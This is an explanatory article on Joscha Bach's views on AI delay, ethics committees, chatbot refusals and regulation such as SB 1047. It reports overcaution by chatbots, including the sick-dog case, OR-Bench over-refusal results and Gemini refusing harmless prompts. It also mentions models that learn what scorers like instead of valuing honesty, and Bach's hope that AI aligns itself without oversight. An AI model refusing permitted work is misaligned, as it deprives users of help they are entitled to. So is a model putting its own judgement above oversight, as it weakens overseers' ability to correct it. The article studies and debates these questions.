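# Joscha Bach on AI regulation, AI ethics and governance

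## Who Joscha Bach is and why he opposes slowing AI down

Joscha Bach (born in 1973 in Weimar, East Germany) is a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who thinks humanity risks more by failing to build advanced AI than by building it. He is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many researchers who fear AGI want laboratories or governments to slow its development until someone knows how to make it safe, but Bach opposes slowing it down. He also distrusts most existing AI rules and ethics bodies, though he accepts some regulation. He has argued for these views mostly in long, digressive podcast interviews, so the dates of his remarks matter.

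Bach studied at Humboldt University in Berlin and earned his doctorate at Osnabrück, where he developed MicroPsi, a software model of a whole mind in which emotion and motivation steer perception and reasoning. He later worked at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics and Intel Labs. His 2023 speaker biography for the CCC, the German hackers' association, listed him at the start-up Liquid AI. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, Rutt introduces him as founder, chairman and chief scientist of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, of which Rutt is chairman emeritus. Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, paid Bach more than $1 million between 2013 and 2019, according to a joint investigation by ZDF, Der Spiegel and Der Standard. Der Standard reported that Liquid AI ended its collaboration with Bach after a US House committee published emails between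 him and Epstein in November 2025.

### The argument against delay

Bach made his case most fully in summer 2023, in a three-hour conversation with the interviewer Michaël Trazzi, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. It starts from the fragility of civilisation. For ages there were a few hundred million people; technology took the number into the billions very quickly, and Bach doubts that anyone knows how to make the result last. He compares humanity to locusts in swarming mode. Once enough locusts switch to rapid breeding, the others must switch too or lose their food, and the whole population overgrazes and suffers for years. (Crowding sets off the switch in real locusts, not the mutation Bach guessed at, and he invited correction.)

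He sees a prisoner's dilemma here, in which each party does better by taking what it can, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back. A country that restrained itself would lose ground to countries that did not. "Per default, we are dead," he told Trazzi. He mainly meant the end of a peaceful technological civilisation with plenty of food, not necessarily human extinction.

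Bach argues that since the Second World War the world has changed faster than anyone could forecast, so leaders improvise and avoid looking far ahead. He sees AGI as the remedy because a trustworthy AI adviser could show anyone about to buy a product or start a business how the choice would affect everyone else. He hopes this would make humanity "coherent", able to pursue common aims as a species.

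This step is weaker than it looks, as Bach's own locust example shows. The players in a prisoner's dilemma can know where their choices lead and still make them. Better forecasts would help with problems caused by ignorance, but to get people out of the locust trap, an AI would have to change what they want or enforce their agreements. Bach does hope for changes on that scale, including human minds that merge with AI, but those are much more speculative than an AI that gives good advice.

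In the later conversation with Rutt, he also called money a kind of AI that already connects eight billion people into "a global intelligence", though an incomplete one that could turn destructive. In 2023 he had told Trazzi that humanity was less like a global brain than like a biofilm, the slime that bacteria form on a surface. If money coordinates people as well as he now suggests, then people can coordinate on a large scale without AGI, which somewhat weakens the case for needing AGI soon.

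Bach also argues that nobody can stop everyone else from building AGI. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. Once they were possible, he says, the leading powers were never going to agree not to build them, and non-proliferation only meant that states with the bomb kept it from others. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its soil in return for promises about its borders, then had no way to enforce those promises. He expects AGI to be at least as tempting, because those without it would fear being ruled by those who had it.

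Bach doubts that even freezing AI at its 2023 level would have worked, because someone might still reach AGI by connecting a hundred copies of an existing language model. To rule this out, governments would probably have to outlaw chips above a certain size. Researchers might then turn to designs that need less hardware, and those designs could be more dangerous. American rules would not bind Russia or Iran, and Bach thinks a hedge fund would be stupid not to try to build AGI.

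Most of this is persuasive against a permanent worldwide ban, but less so against a modest slowdown. Non-proliferation did not abolish nuclear weapons, but it has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, and many advocates of a slowdown want roughly the same for AGI, with only a small number of builders. Trazzi made nearly this point when he said that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were two or three years ahead of everyone else, they could use that lead to work on safety.

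Bach's replies to Trazzi also seem inconsistent. He called AGI "pretty much certain", yet he warned that another AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse, might make humanity miss its last chance to build it, because technological society may not last many more decades. If nobody can prevent AGI, campaigners for a pause cannot cause the loss he fears. If they can cause it, people have more control over the technology than he allows, and could use some of that control to steer it. The best way to resolve this is to claim only that a pause would restrain careful developers and leave the work to less careful ones. Bach says something close to this when he tells Trazzi that people can change who builds AGI and whether it emerges in the middle of a conflict.

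### Photosynthesis and the record of delay

Trazzi put a brutal hypothetical to him: would he let his wife and children die so that a thousand new AGIs could exist and experience the world more richly than they did? Bach answered with a thought experiment. Imagine a microbe living off chemical gradients at an undersea vent, and clever enough to notice that some of its neighbours are experimenting with photosynthesis. It might propose a delay of a few billion years, since the new process will displace a great many microbes. But without photosynthesis there would have been no plants, no animals to eat them and no people. The old microbes did not even die out, Bach adds, since their kind still lives at the vents. A world without AGI, in his view, would be like a world without photosynthesis. (He cast a cyanobacterium as the hesitant microbe, which is backwards: cyanobacteria were the ones that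 brought oxygen-producing photosynthesis into the world.)

Trazzi liked the analogy and then asked about the odds. If the microbes had a 10% chance of the richer world and a 90% chance that everyone dies, they would not press the button. This is a good point, but Bach moved on to the forests of *The Lord of the Rings* and never answered it. We know that photosynthesis turned out well for life because we descend from the organisms that benefited, and nobody can look back on AGI that way.

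The comparison also involves a value judgement. It treats photosynthesis as good because it benefited life as a whole, even though it displaced existing microbes. Bach accepts that standard. He cares about richer consciousness existing in the world and regards its human form as temporary. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, rejected the standard when the two debated in June 2023. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), Leahy says that he cares about his friends and family and does not want them, or Bach, to die. Someone who shares Leahy's priorities can accept the biology in the analogy and still want to slow AI down.

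Bach also makes a more practical argument. He asked Trazzi whether he had ever seen anything get better because people delayed it. If engineers had slowed their work on cars, he said, cars would have arrived later and been worse. An internet developed more slowly would have been useless, he said, because regulators would have caught up and blocked innovation. Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as a case where holding back had helped. Bach replied, fairly, that nobody had scheduled a nuclear war and then postponed it.

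A better example is the sedative thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up its approval and asked for more data, while evidence of nerve damage and then of severe birth defects came in from abroad. Her delay spared many American children. It worked because information arrived while she waited. The right test for slowing AI down seems to be whether people would likewise learn something in the extra years that they could not learn in time by continuing. Cars became safer through use because societies survived each crash and could write rules afterwards, but that method fails if nobody can recover from the first serious accident. Bach conceded to Trazzi that AI might be the first technology for which his optimism about human inventions fails, but said he would find that "somewhat surprising".

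### How dangerous he thinks AGI is

Bach opposes slowing AI down even though he thinks AGI could be dangerous. He has called himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". By doom he means that people will share the planet with systems that are more intelligent and more conscious than they are, and that will take over many of their decisions. He expects those decisions to be better than ours. He told Trazzi that an AGI might destroy humanity in a hostile act, but that this was "not super likely". He worries more about an AGI that is born into a war with other AIs and with human factions, and strips the planet before it can work out whether it should cooperate with anyone. This is partly why he wants a research initiative on AI consciousness. He hopes that a conscious AI would conclude for itself that cooperation is right.

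Bach disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting AGI development worldwide, largely over the remedy. He traces Yudkowsky's fear to Stanisław Lem and others who worked it out in the 1960s and 1970s, and he treats it as describing one set of outcomes among many possible futures. He objects to freezing the world in its present state, which he thinks would preserve a great deal of suffering and still end in a crash. Trazzi countered that Yudkowsky only wants time to build AGI safely.

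When Trazzi asked Bach whether he feared a race towards AGI or thought that faster was better, Bach said "Neither", although he later complained in the same conversation that AI research was still too slow.

### What more time could buy

Leahy agreed with Bach in the debate that humanity by default ends in ruin, like any intelligent species that cannot coordinate. But the ruin he describes is one or more AGIs with more or less random values and no concern for life on earth. Whereas Bach finds hope in coherence, Leahy argues that superintelligent systems would be able to coordinate with one another, and so could coordinate against people. He wants humans to use the control they still have. He thinks that with enough time and effort, they could develop both the technology and the institutions to build an AGI that benefits them.

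Bach is less confident that people have that control. Earlier in the debate he had compared civilisation to an irresponsible child with no sense of duty to its own survival, and he argued that global control of AI is unrealistic. Leahy told him that if people really lack that control, they are finished, and Bach should spend his remaining time with his family. This describes what follows if Bach is right, but gives no reason to think he is wrong. To show that he is wrong, Leahy would need cases of rivals who held back from something this useful.

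Trazzi agreed that a complete stop was impossible, but argued that some slowing, along with much more work on safety, would raise the odds of reaching the future that he and Bach both want. Some of that work, such as studying a model's internal activity for signs of deception, needs no slowdown. The two men's remaining disagreement was about the value of the extra years a slowdown would provide.

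Let p be the chance of a good outcome if developers build AGI now, and q the chance if they wait d years and use the time well. Let h be the chance, in any one year, that civilisation collapses for some other reason and never gets to build AGI. Waiting then pays when

q(1 − h)^d > p

All the numbers that follow are invented. With p = 0.5, h = 1% and d = 10, civilisation has about a 90% chance of lasting through the wait, so q must exceed about 0.553. Ten years of safety work would have to lift the odds from 50% to a little over 55%. Keeping p at 0.5 and varying the other two terms gives these thresholds for q:

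| Yearly collapse risk (h) | Wait of 10 years | Wait of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| 0.1% | 0.505 | 0.515 |
| 1% | 0.553 | 0.676 |
| 5% | 0.835 | impossible |

At the low annual risks of collapse, almost any progress on safety justifies the wait. At 5% a year, waiting thirty years would be a mistake even if it made AGI perfectly safe. The case for waiting also depends on the starting odds. Trazzi suggested that the chance of success by default might be 10%, or even 1%. At 10%, a ten-year wait with h = 1% is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.111. For someone who already put p at 0.95, no value of q would justify the same wait, because the chance of collapse in the meantime would exceed the remaining risk from AGI.

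The formula assumes that the pause holds, which Bach denies. Suppose a ten-year pause would raise the odds to 0.7 if everyone kept to it, but if it failed, less careful builders would go ahead at once with odds of 0.4. With h = 1% and p = 0.5 as before, the pause is worth attempting only if its chance of holding is above about 43%. This seems to me the strongest form of Bach's position, and it does not require civilisation to be near collapse.

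When Trazzi asked Bach for the probability that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, Bach said he could not give one because too many factors interact and fifty-year forecasts are usually terrible. His caution is reasonable, but his argument still lacks its most important number. Trazzi had noticed that "by default, we're dead" could refer to the next century or to the next few million years, and a decade's delay would do serious harm only on the first reading.

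### The view in 2025

Bach still held this position in June 2025, when he told an audience at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness that he was "much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it", according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He said climate change, supervolcanoes and humanity's failure to stay aligned with its own survival were more likely to kill people than a runaway algorithm, and described the present as a technological bubble that people should use while it lasts.

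Bach's reason, as quoted by Benzinga, is that something is certain to drive humanity extinct given enough time. This is true, but it does little to support the case against delay. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, humanity would have less than a one in twenty thousand chance of lasting a hundred thousand years, yet the risk of extinction during a ten-year wait would be only about 0.1%. Supervolcanoes belong on this slow timescale, since their eruptions are many thousands of years apart. A short delay would carry a large risk only if the bubble were likely to burst within decades. Bach suggested this to Trazzi in 2023 but has not put a number on it.

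An undated summary of a talk with Bach, Alchemist Accelerator's *Are Machines Already Conscious?*, emphasises a different danger, that people will lose their agency to systems that are not conscious. This fits what he told Trazzi, that the biggest danger is the absence of any conscious, self-aware AI. Someone with this worry about which kind of AI gets built could either favour or oppose delay.

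## His criticism of AI ethics and safety committees

Bach dislikes delay, and he criticizes the people who review AI systems and decide what they may do. He thinks they overlook the benefits they block when they prevent harm. He also thinks that many of them adopt their group's opinions, and that the usual way of training AI to behave teaches it to obey without understanding why.

### Red teams and green teams

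Trazzi asked Bach in 2023 how much of the money going into AI should go into making it safe, and guessed that the share was then 1% or less. Bach responded by asking how much Hollywood should spend on making films safe. He said Oliver Stone's *Natural Born Killers* arguably glorifies violence and might inspire a school shooter. Hollywood could spend half its budget on a watchdog to stop such films in advance, without proof that they cause violence. Bach thinks this would kill the film industry.

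He told The Inside View that every company with a red team, which looks for ways a system could fail or be misused, also needs a green team to look for the good it could do and what would be lost by restricting it. Ethics committees have an incentive to prevent things, he says, so they neglect the harm that prevention does. He argues that a red team could easily have predicted many of the early Internet's problems correctly, such as pornography, but that if those problems had been treated as a reason to stop, people would have had no Amazon to rely on in the pandemic. He also imagined an "Internet FDA", modelled on the American drug regulator, that would make the founder of a new Facebook pay millions or even a billion dollars for approval.

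Hollywood had a watchdog of this kind. From 1934 to 1968, the Production Code office read scripts before filming and could withhold its seal of approval. The industry made *Casablanca* under this system, so Bach is wrong that such a body must kill an industry. But nobody can list the films that studios never tried to make, and this is the kind of loss he wants a green team to look for.

A red team is also different from a censor. It reports flaws, which engineers can often fix, and someone else decides about release. Bach's argument applies best to bodies that can block a product, and drug regulation supports him there. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the American market. Reviewers get no similar recognition for approving a good drug a year early, and patients who die during a year's delay may never know that the drug could have helped them. AIDS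 patients in the late 1980s did know what they were missing. They acted as something close to a green team when they protested at the FDA and helped win faster routes to approval.

Bach went further and told Trazzi that no AI company has an incentive to do green teaming. This is hard to believe, since AI companies make money by selling useful products, but it is more plausible for benefits that bring in no revenue or carry a legal risk.

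A green team could also mislead a company by adding up gains and losses that fall on different people. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The users got what they asked for, but the people in the photographs were harmed and had no say. A green team would therefore have to report who benefits as well as how much.

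### The sick dog and the cost of refusing

As an example of a benefit lost to safety restrictions, Bach described a man whose vets could not diagnose his sick dog. The man gave ChatGPT the symptoms and took its suggestion to a vet, who thought it made sense, and the dog lived. (Bach was probably recalling Sassy, a border collie whose owner told her story online in March 2023.) Bach said in summer 2023 that anyone who asked now would be told that a large language model cannot give medical advice, even about an animal and even if the owner accepts that the answer may be wrong. He said the owner could instead pay a professional hundreds or thousands of dollars for a diagnosis that may also be wrong. Bach blamed OpenAI's wish to satisfy people he calls "safetyists", and thought the restrictions made the product worse without making it safe.

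Refusals can protect users too. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. Nobody checked the chatbot's advice for him, as a vet did in the dog's case. These two cases don't show how often chatbots help or hurt.

To decide whether a chatbot should refuse some type of request, one would need to know four things. Let m be the share of people asking who would do harm with the answer, s the chance that a refusal actually stops them, H the size of the harm, and B the value of the answer to everyone else. Refusing is worthwhile when

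m · s · H > (1 − m) · B

Hardly anyone who asks about a sick dog means harm, and B can be large, so Bach is right unless bad advice is common enough to make B negative. Trazzi pressed him on a harder case, a chatbot that helps someone design a new pathogen. Bach replied that the papers were already public, that a chatbot's version was worse than the papers, and that the real obstacle was the dedication needed to build a lab and make everything work. In the formula's terms, he was saying that s is close to zero.

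The share of dangerous askers whom a refusal would stop matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one asker in ten million would go on to kill a million people. If refusing stops a tenth of such askers, it saves on average one life per hundred requests, and few honest biology questions are important enough to justify losing that many lives. If it stops only one in ten thousand of them, it saves one life per hundred thousand requests, and answering looks much more reasonable.

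Later evidence counts against Bach's claim that a chatbot could not supply practical lab knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested virologists and AI models on hard questions about practical problems in the lab. The virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the Internet, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. This does not show that a novice with a chatbot could make a virus.

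Researchers have also started to measure how much useful help models refuse to give. For *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded alarming, then had other models filter out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories. They tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest prompts, and added 600 toxic ones so that a model could not do well by answering everything. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts mostly refused more of the harmless ones too.

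This supports Bach's claim that caution has drawbacks. But the researchers chose borderline prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how often chatbots refuse ordinary users, and no one in the test needed help with a real problem such as a sick dog. The models tested are also old now. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. To settle the matter, companies would have to publish how often their models refuse legitimate requests in real use, how those refusals affect people, and how much harm the same rules prevent.

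### Group opinion and Emily Bender

In the June 2023 debate with Leahy on Machine Learning Street Talk, about nine minutes in, Bach said that groups often form their opinions on AI from "group dynamics" and incentives. He developed the point with Trazzi, saying that people still assume there is a consensus and that accredited people hold it. He compared this to Catholic scholars certifying one another in the right view of the world. He would like a language model to justify every part of an answer by tracing it back to sources and observations, and to list the alternatives. He also suggested having ChatGPT go through whole academic disciplines and check whether each paper's citations support it.

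This would be a good test of any field, AI ethics included. But having a motive for a belief does not make the belief false. AI developers have group loyalties and large financial incentives too, so the argument would count just as much against optimism.

Bach mainly criticized Emily Bender by name. She is a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of claims about language models. He told Trazzi that she "doesn't actually understand AI". He described her as believing that AI cannot know meaning because only people can create it, between themselves, and he called this view philosophically unsound. He was about as critical of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said that a debate between Altman and Bender would be pointless because both were "just doing politics".

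Bender's argument is narrower than Bach's summary of it. In the Carnegie Council interview *Lingüística, sistemas automatizados y el poder de la IA*, she says that languages are systems of signs, which pair a form with a meaning, and that from a linguist's perspective large language models therefore cannot understand. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), her earlier paper with Alexander Koller, develops this argument by imagining two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

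Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning from it. Bach's version has some basis, since they stress the role of shared attention between people in how children learn to speak. But he leaves out that they think a system might learn meaning if its training also connected words to the world. Their octopus thought experiment is less convincing than it was in 2020, since chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, though Bender could reply that good answers do not prove understanding. Still, their argument rests on premises that can be disputed, and it was never an accredited consensus. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% did not.

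Much of AI ethics does not depend on this dispute. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of images from the generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men running companies, rarely showed women as doctors or judges, and showed men with dark skin committing crimes. Someone can object to these images even if they think the model understands every word.

### Google Gemini's images

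Attempts to correct such stereotypes can go badly wrong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) announced in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had stopped it from generating images of people, three weeks after launch. In his explanation, quoted in the newsletter The Tynan Files, he said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

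*The Gemini Incident Continues*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), collects similar failures in Gemini's text answers. Gemini declined to give the Houthi movement's slogan, which Google's own search engine supplied at once. It helped with an Ethereum staking operation but not with Bitcoin mining. Mowshowitz objected most to this uneven treatment, because a user who is plainly refused at least knows it and can ask elsewhere.

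The episode makes a good case for green teaming. One person assigned to list legitimate requests that the new tuning would spoil could have found the soldiers in an afternoon. The episode is weaker evidence against AI ethicists in general. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, thought Google had failed to distinguish between uses. Mowshowitz reports her proposal that a system should work out whether the user wants historical accuracy or an imagined world, and refuse only what is harmful, such as deepfakes. Although Mowshowitz called Gemini an epic failure of "AI ethics", he found this proposal eminently reasonable and said that some people in the field do good work on algorithmic bias.

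### Ethics washing

Other critics think corporate ethics prevents too little. They call it "ethics washing" when a company or government uses ethical language to look responsible and avoid binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about the European Commission's expert group on AI, on which he had served. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote that industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing the phrase, and they succeeded.

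Ethics staff inside companies have not always had much power either. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, Mitchell's co-lead, to withdraw a paper she had written with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models, or take her name off it. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google fired Mitchell, who had also co-written the paper, a few months later.

Bach is closer to these critics than he sounds. When Trazzi suggested that chatbots avoid offensive remarks for the company's own good, Bach agreed that the aim was to prevent bad press and bad regulation. A company protecting its image has good reason to refuse an awkward question from a dog owner, because it loses little by refusing. It has much less reason to hold back a profitable product that harms outsiders. So both complaints can be true of the same company, and a green team would help only with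 the needless refusals.

### Reward and punishment

Bach also objects to how developers train AI to behave. He told Trazzi that people lie either to gain an advantage or because they fear punishment for telling the truth, and he thinks developers are giving AI the second reason. Usually, people or another model score a system's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Bach suspects that the developers grew up the same way, knowing that others would punish them for doing wrong but not why it was wrong. He wants AI that can work out and even prove what it ought to do.

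Punishment is only a metaphor here, since training adjusts numbers and need not cause fear. But the underlying problem is real. A system that values honesty and one that has learned what its scorers like can give the same answers, and get the same scores, until they meet a situation the scoring didn't cover.

Trazzi replied that training, like raising children, needs some kind of pressure, and that the question is which kind. Bach said that he was a vegetarian but would not punish his children for eating meat; he wanted them to know what their choices implied. When Trazzi asked whether he would punish anything, Bach said of course. He said his family is non-violent because the parents keep a monopoly on violence, which they had used once. He also approves of paying the police to enforce speed limits, even against himself. So he accepts punishment as a backstop but objects to making it the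 whole of an agent's morality.

His alternative would be difficult for present AI systems, which he described in the same conversation as golems that follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue. It would also require proving ethics, which philosophers have not managed to do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has the more modest aim of teaching an AI the reasons for its rules. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Whereas Bach hopes that a conscious AI will align itself, the constitution generally puts human oversight ahead of Claude's own ethical judgement, so that people can correct the model if training has given it mistaken values.

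Some evidence suggests that this approach can work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the scores, but did not help in separate audits. This favours Bach's view that drilling the right answers is not enough, although the models might behave differently in real dilemmas.

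## Incumbents, the EU AI Act and US proposals

Bach thinks lawmaking has much the same fault as ethics committees. He told Trazzi in 2023 that AI regulation "currently has the wrong incentives", so it would stop useful AI but not dangerous AI. He argued that costly rules shut out companies that can't afford to comply, that lawmakers don't answer for bad results, and that news organisations attack technology firms partly because the two compete for advertising.

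### Who can afford the rules

Bach's "Internet FDA" was partly a point about competition, since very few founders could pay for its approval. The drug industry only partly supports this point. Small companies originate more than half of new drugs, but many sell or license a promising drug to a large company before the most expensive trials. Costly approval has not stopped newcomers from inventing drugs, but it often means they need an established company to reach the market.

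Bach suspected OpenAI of wanting rules that would keep others out. He told Trazzi that even if OpenAI got a regulation that made language models impossible or expensive to build in the US, people elsewhere would build them. In The Inside View's transcript, he says the regulation would burden "incumbents", but OpenAI was an incumbent, so the remark makes sense only if he meant new entrants. He was describing regulatory capture, in which a law or regulator comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public.

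He probably had in mind a proposal that Sam Altman made to a US Senate subcommittee that May. Altman wanted a new agency that could license AI development above some level of capability and revoke those licences. He also said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the other leaders, and that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

This exemption matters because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $2 million (an invented figure). That would triple the costs of a start-up with a budget of $1 million, but add only 2% to the costs of a company spending $100 million. A threshold between those budgets protects the start-up. Bach can't easily object to the larger company's 2% increase, because when Trazzi worried that newcomers could no longer afford to train large models, he replied that $100 million was the scale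 of a major Hollywood production and that investors were keen.

But OpenAI had more to fear from the next well-funded laboratory than from tiny start-ups. One example was Elon Musk's xAI, which Bach described to Trazzi as about 20 people who might take the lead. A company like that could cross a capability threshold with its first serious model, and would then need a regulator's permission before it had earned any money. So Bach had good reason to distrust licensing, even with Altman's exemption.

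It is unclear whether Altman proposed licensing to hold back rivals. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI was a far larger incumbent, so it had more to gain from licensing than before if licensing kept out competitors.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, is a better test because Bach took a public position on it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties.

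Bach signed *Open Letter*, which asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. He is listed 16th of 228 signatories, as "AI Strategist". The page gives its last update as September 2023, presumably a slip for 2024. The letter warns that the bill would stifle open-source AI and small businesses, and says its signatories support evidence-based regulation that makes AI safer. Many signatories added messages, and one urged Newsom to respect the opposition of "brilliant AI thinkers like Joscha Bach". Bach added none, so it is unclear which arguments persuaded him.

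OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although several signatories called it regulatory capture by big companies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, backed the bill in *In Support of SB 1047* and noted that Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Fortune (2024) lists the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the critics. Supporters include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, called the bill a "light touch" first step.

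The bill had also become weaker by the time Bach signed. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus lamented that legislators had dropped a new state agency, certification under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe.

The letter's best argument, which does not depend on regulatory capture, comes from Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at NVIDIA. Jain wrote that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations have already trained, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to release them. Exempting small developers doesn't solve this, because they would still lose the models that large companies withhold over legal risk. Nobody knows how many releases the bill would have prevented. Supporters could reply that a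 company unwilling to take reasonable care against mass casualties should not release the model.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. This is close to Bach's own preference for regulating particular uses. California and New York then passed milder laws that reserve their main duties for large companies:

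| Proposal | Whom it covers | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence (2023) | Developers above an unspecified level of capability | Get a licence from a federal agency | Congress has not enacted it |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Models costing over $100 million and using over 10^26 operations | Safety plan, shutdown, reasonable care | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Full duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
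| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A revenue threshold answers Bach's worry better than a compute threshold, because it spares a future startup like xAI the heavier duties until it has customers. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $3 billion before it had a product. If it trained a dangerous model, only SB 53's lighter duties would apply, such as reporting serious incidents.

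These laws have not ended the accusations of regulatory capture. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture based on fear. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little more of it. But the competitors who face the full duties are also very large companies, and writing a similar document is unlikely to do them much harm.

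Capture can also mean that an industry gets weaker rules, or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda. The interviews show what experts fear, but not how often it happens. Political spending in 2025 was consistent with these fears. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

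Professions that want protection from AI are a better example for Bach, though he only touched on them. He told Trazzi that self-driving cars would be very bad for taxi drivers, but public transport does not exist to create work. In 2023 California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Newsom vetoed that too. The union had real safety arguments, but it also had an obvious interest in the result.

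Bach has interests of his own, since Liquid AI, where he worked, builds language models and would gain from rules that burden newcomers less. Anyone who discounts OpenAI's views on regulation because of its business should discount his for the same reason, though his interests don't make him wrong about SB 1047.

He has said little about other American policy. He seems to have made no clear statement on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. He has said more about open source. He told Trazzi that open source had always been beneficial and kept proprietary software honest, but that open-sourcing pathogens was a bad idea, and that he had no opinion yet on open models as capable as a person. In Digital Disruption's *Joscha Bach* (2026), he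 welcomes the open models that let academics and private individuals do research, and says he hadn't expected things to go so well.

### The press as a competitor

Bach told Trazzi that *The New York Times* hates Silicon Valley because social media took much of its advertising and broke the press's monopoly on public opinion. He thinks journalists fear that AI will do the same and also replace them, since they too are "just completing prompts". He thinks OpenAI was foolish to make its chatbot blander in the hope of better coverage, and should have told journalists openly that it was their competitor.

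He still held this view in June 2026, when he told Digital Disruption that negative coverage rose dramatically once the paper's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, decided that AI threatened its business. He also blamed the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, for using a cryptocurrency windfall of about $600 million to lobby against AI in the European Union and elsewhere.

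The Times has a stake. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. But advertising brought in only about a fifth of its revenue that year, and subscriptions about two-thirds, so an AI that summarises its articles for free is probably a bigger threat than one that sells advertisements. Other publishers, including Axel Springer and News Corp, have sold OpenAI the right to use their articles. If Bach is right about motives, their papers should have become friendlier to AI after signing, compared with papers without a deal. Someone could check this, but Bach gave neither interviewer any such evidence.

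Bach is right that campaigners with money try to shape European law, but they have plenty of opposition. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, estimated in 2023 that the digital industry was spending €113 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. OpenAI was among the lobbyists. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials the year before that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI had therefore already sought lighter rules in Brussels by the time Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system.

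### Cookie banners and the GDPR

Bach's main European example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. He said its most visible result was the cookie banner, which people click away dozens of times a day without reading. He added that the law did nothing to stop hackers or companies like the American credit agency Equifax from leaking data.

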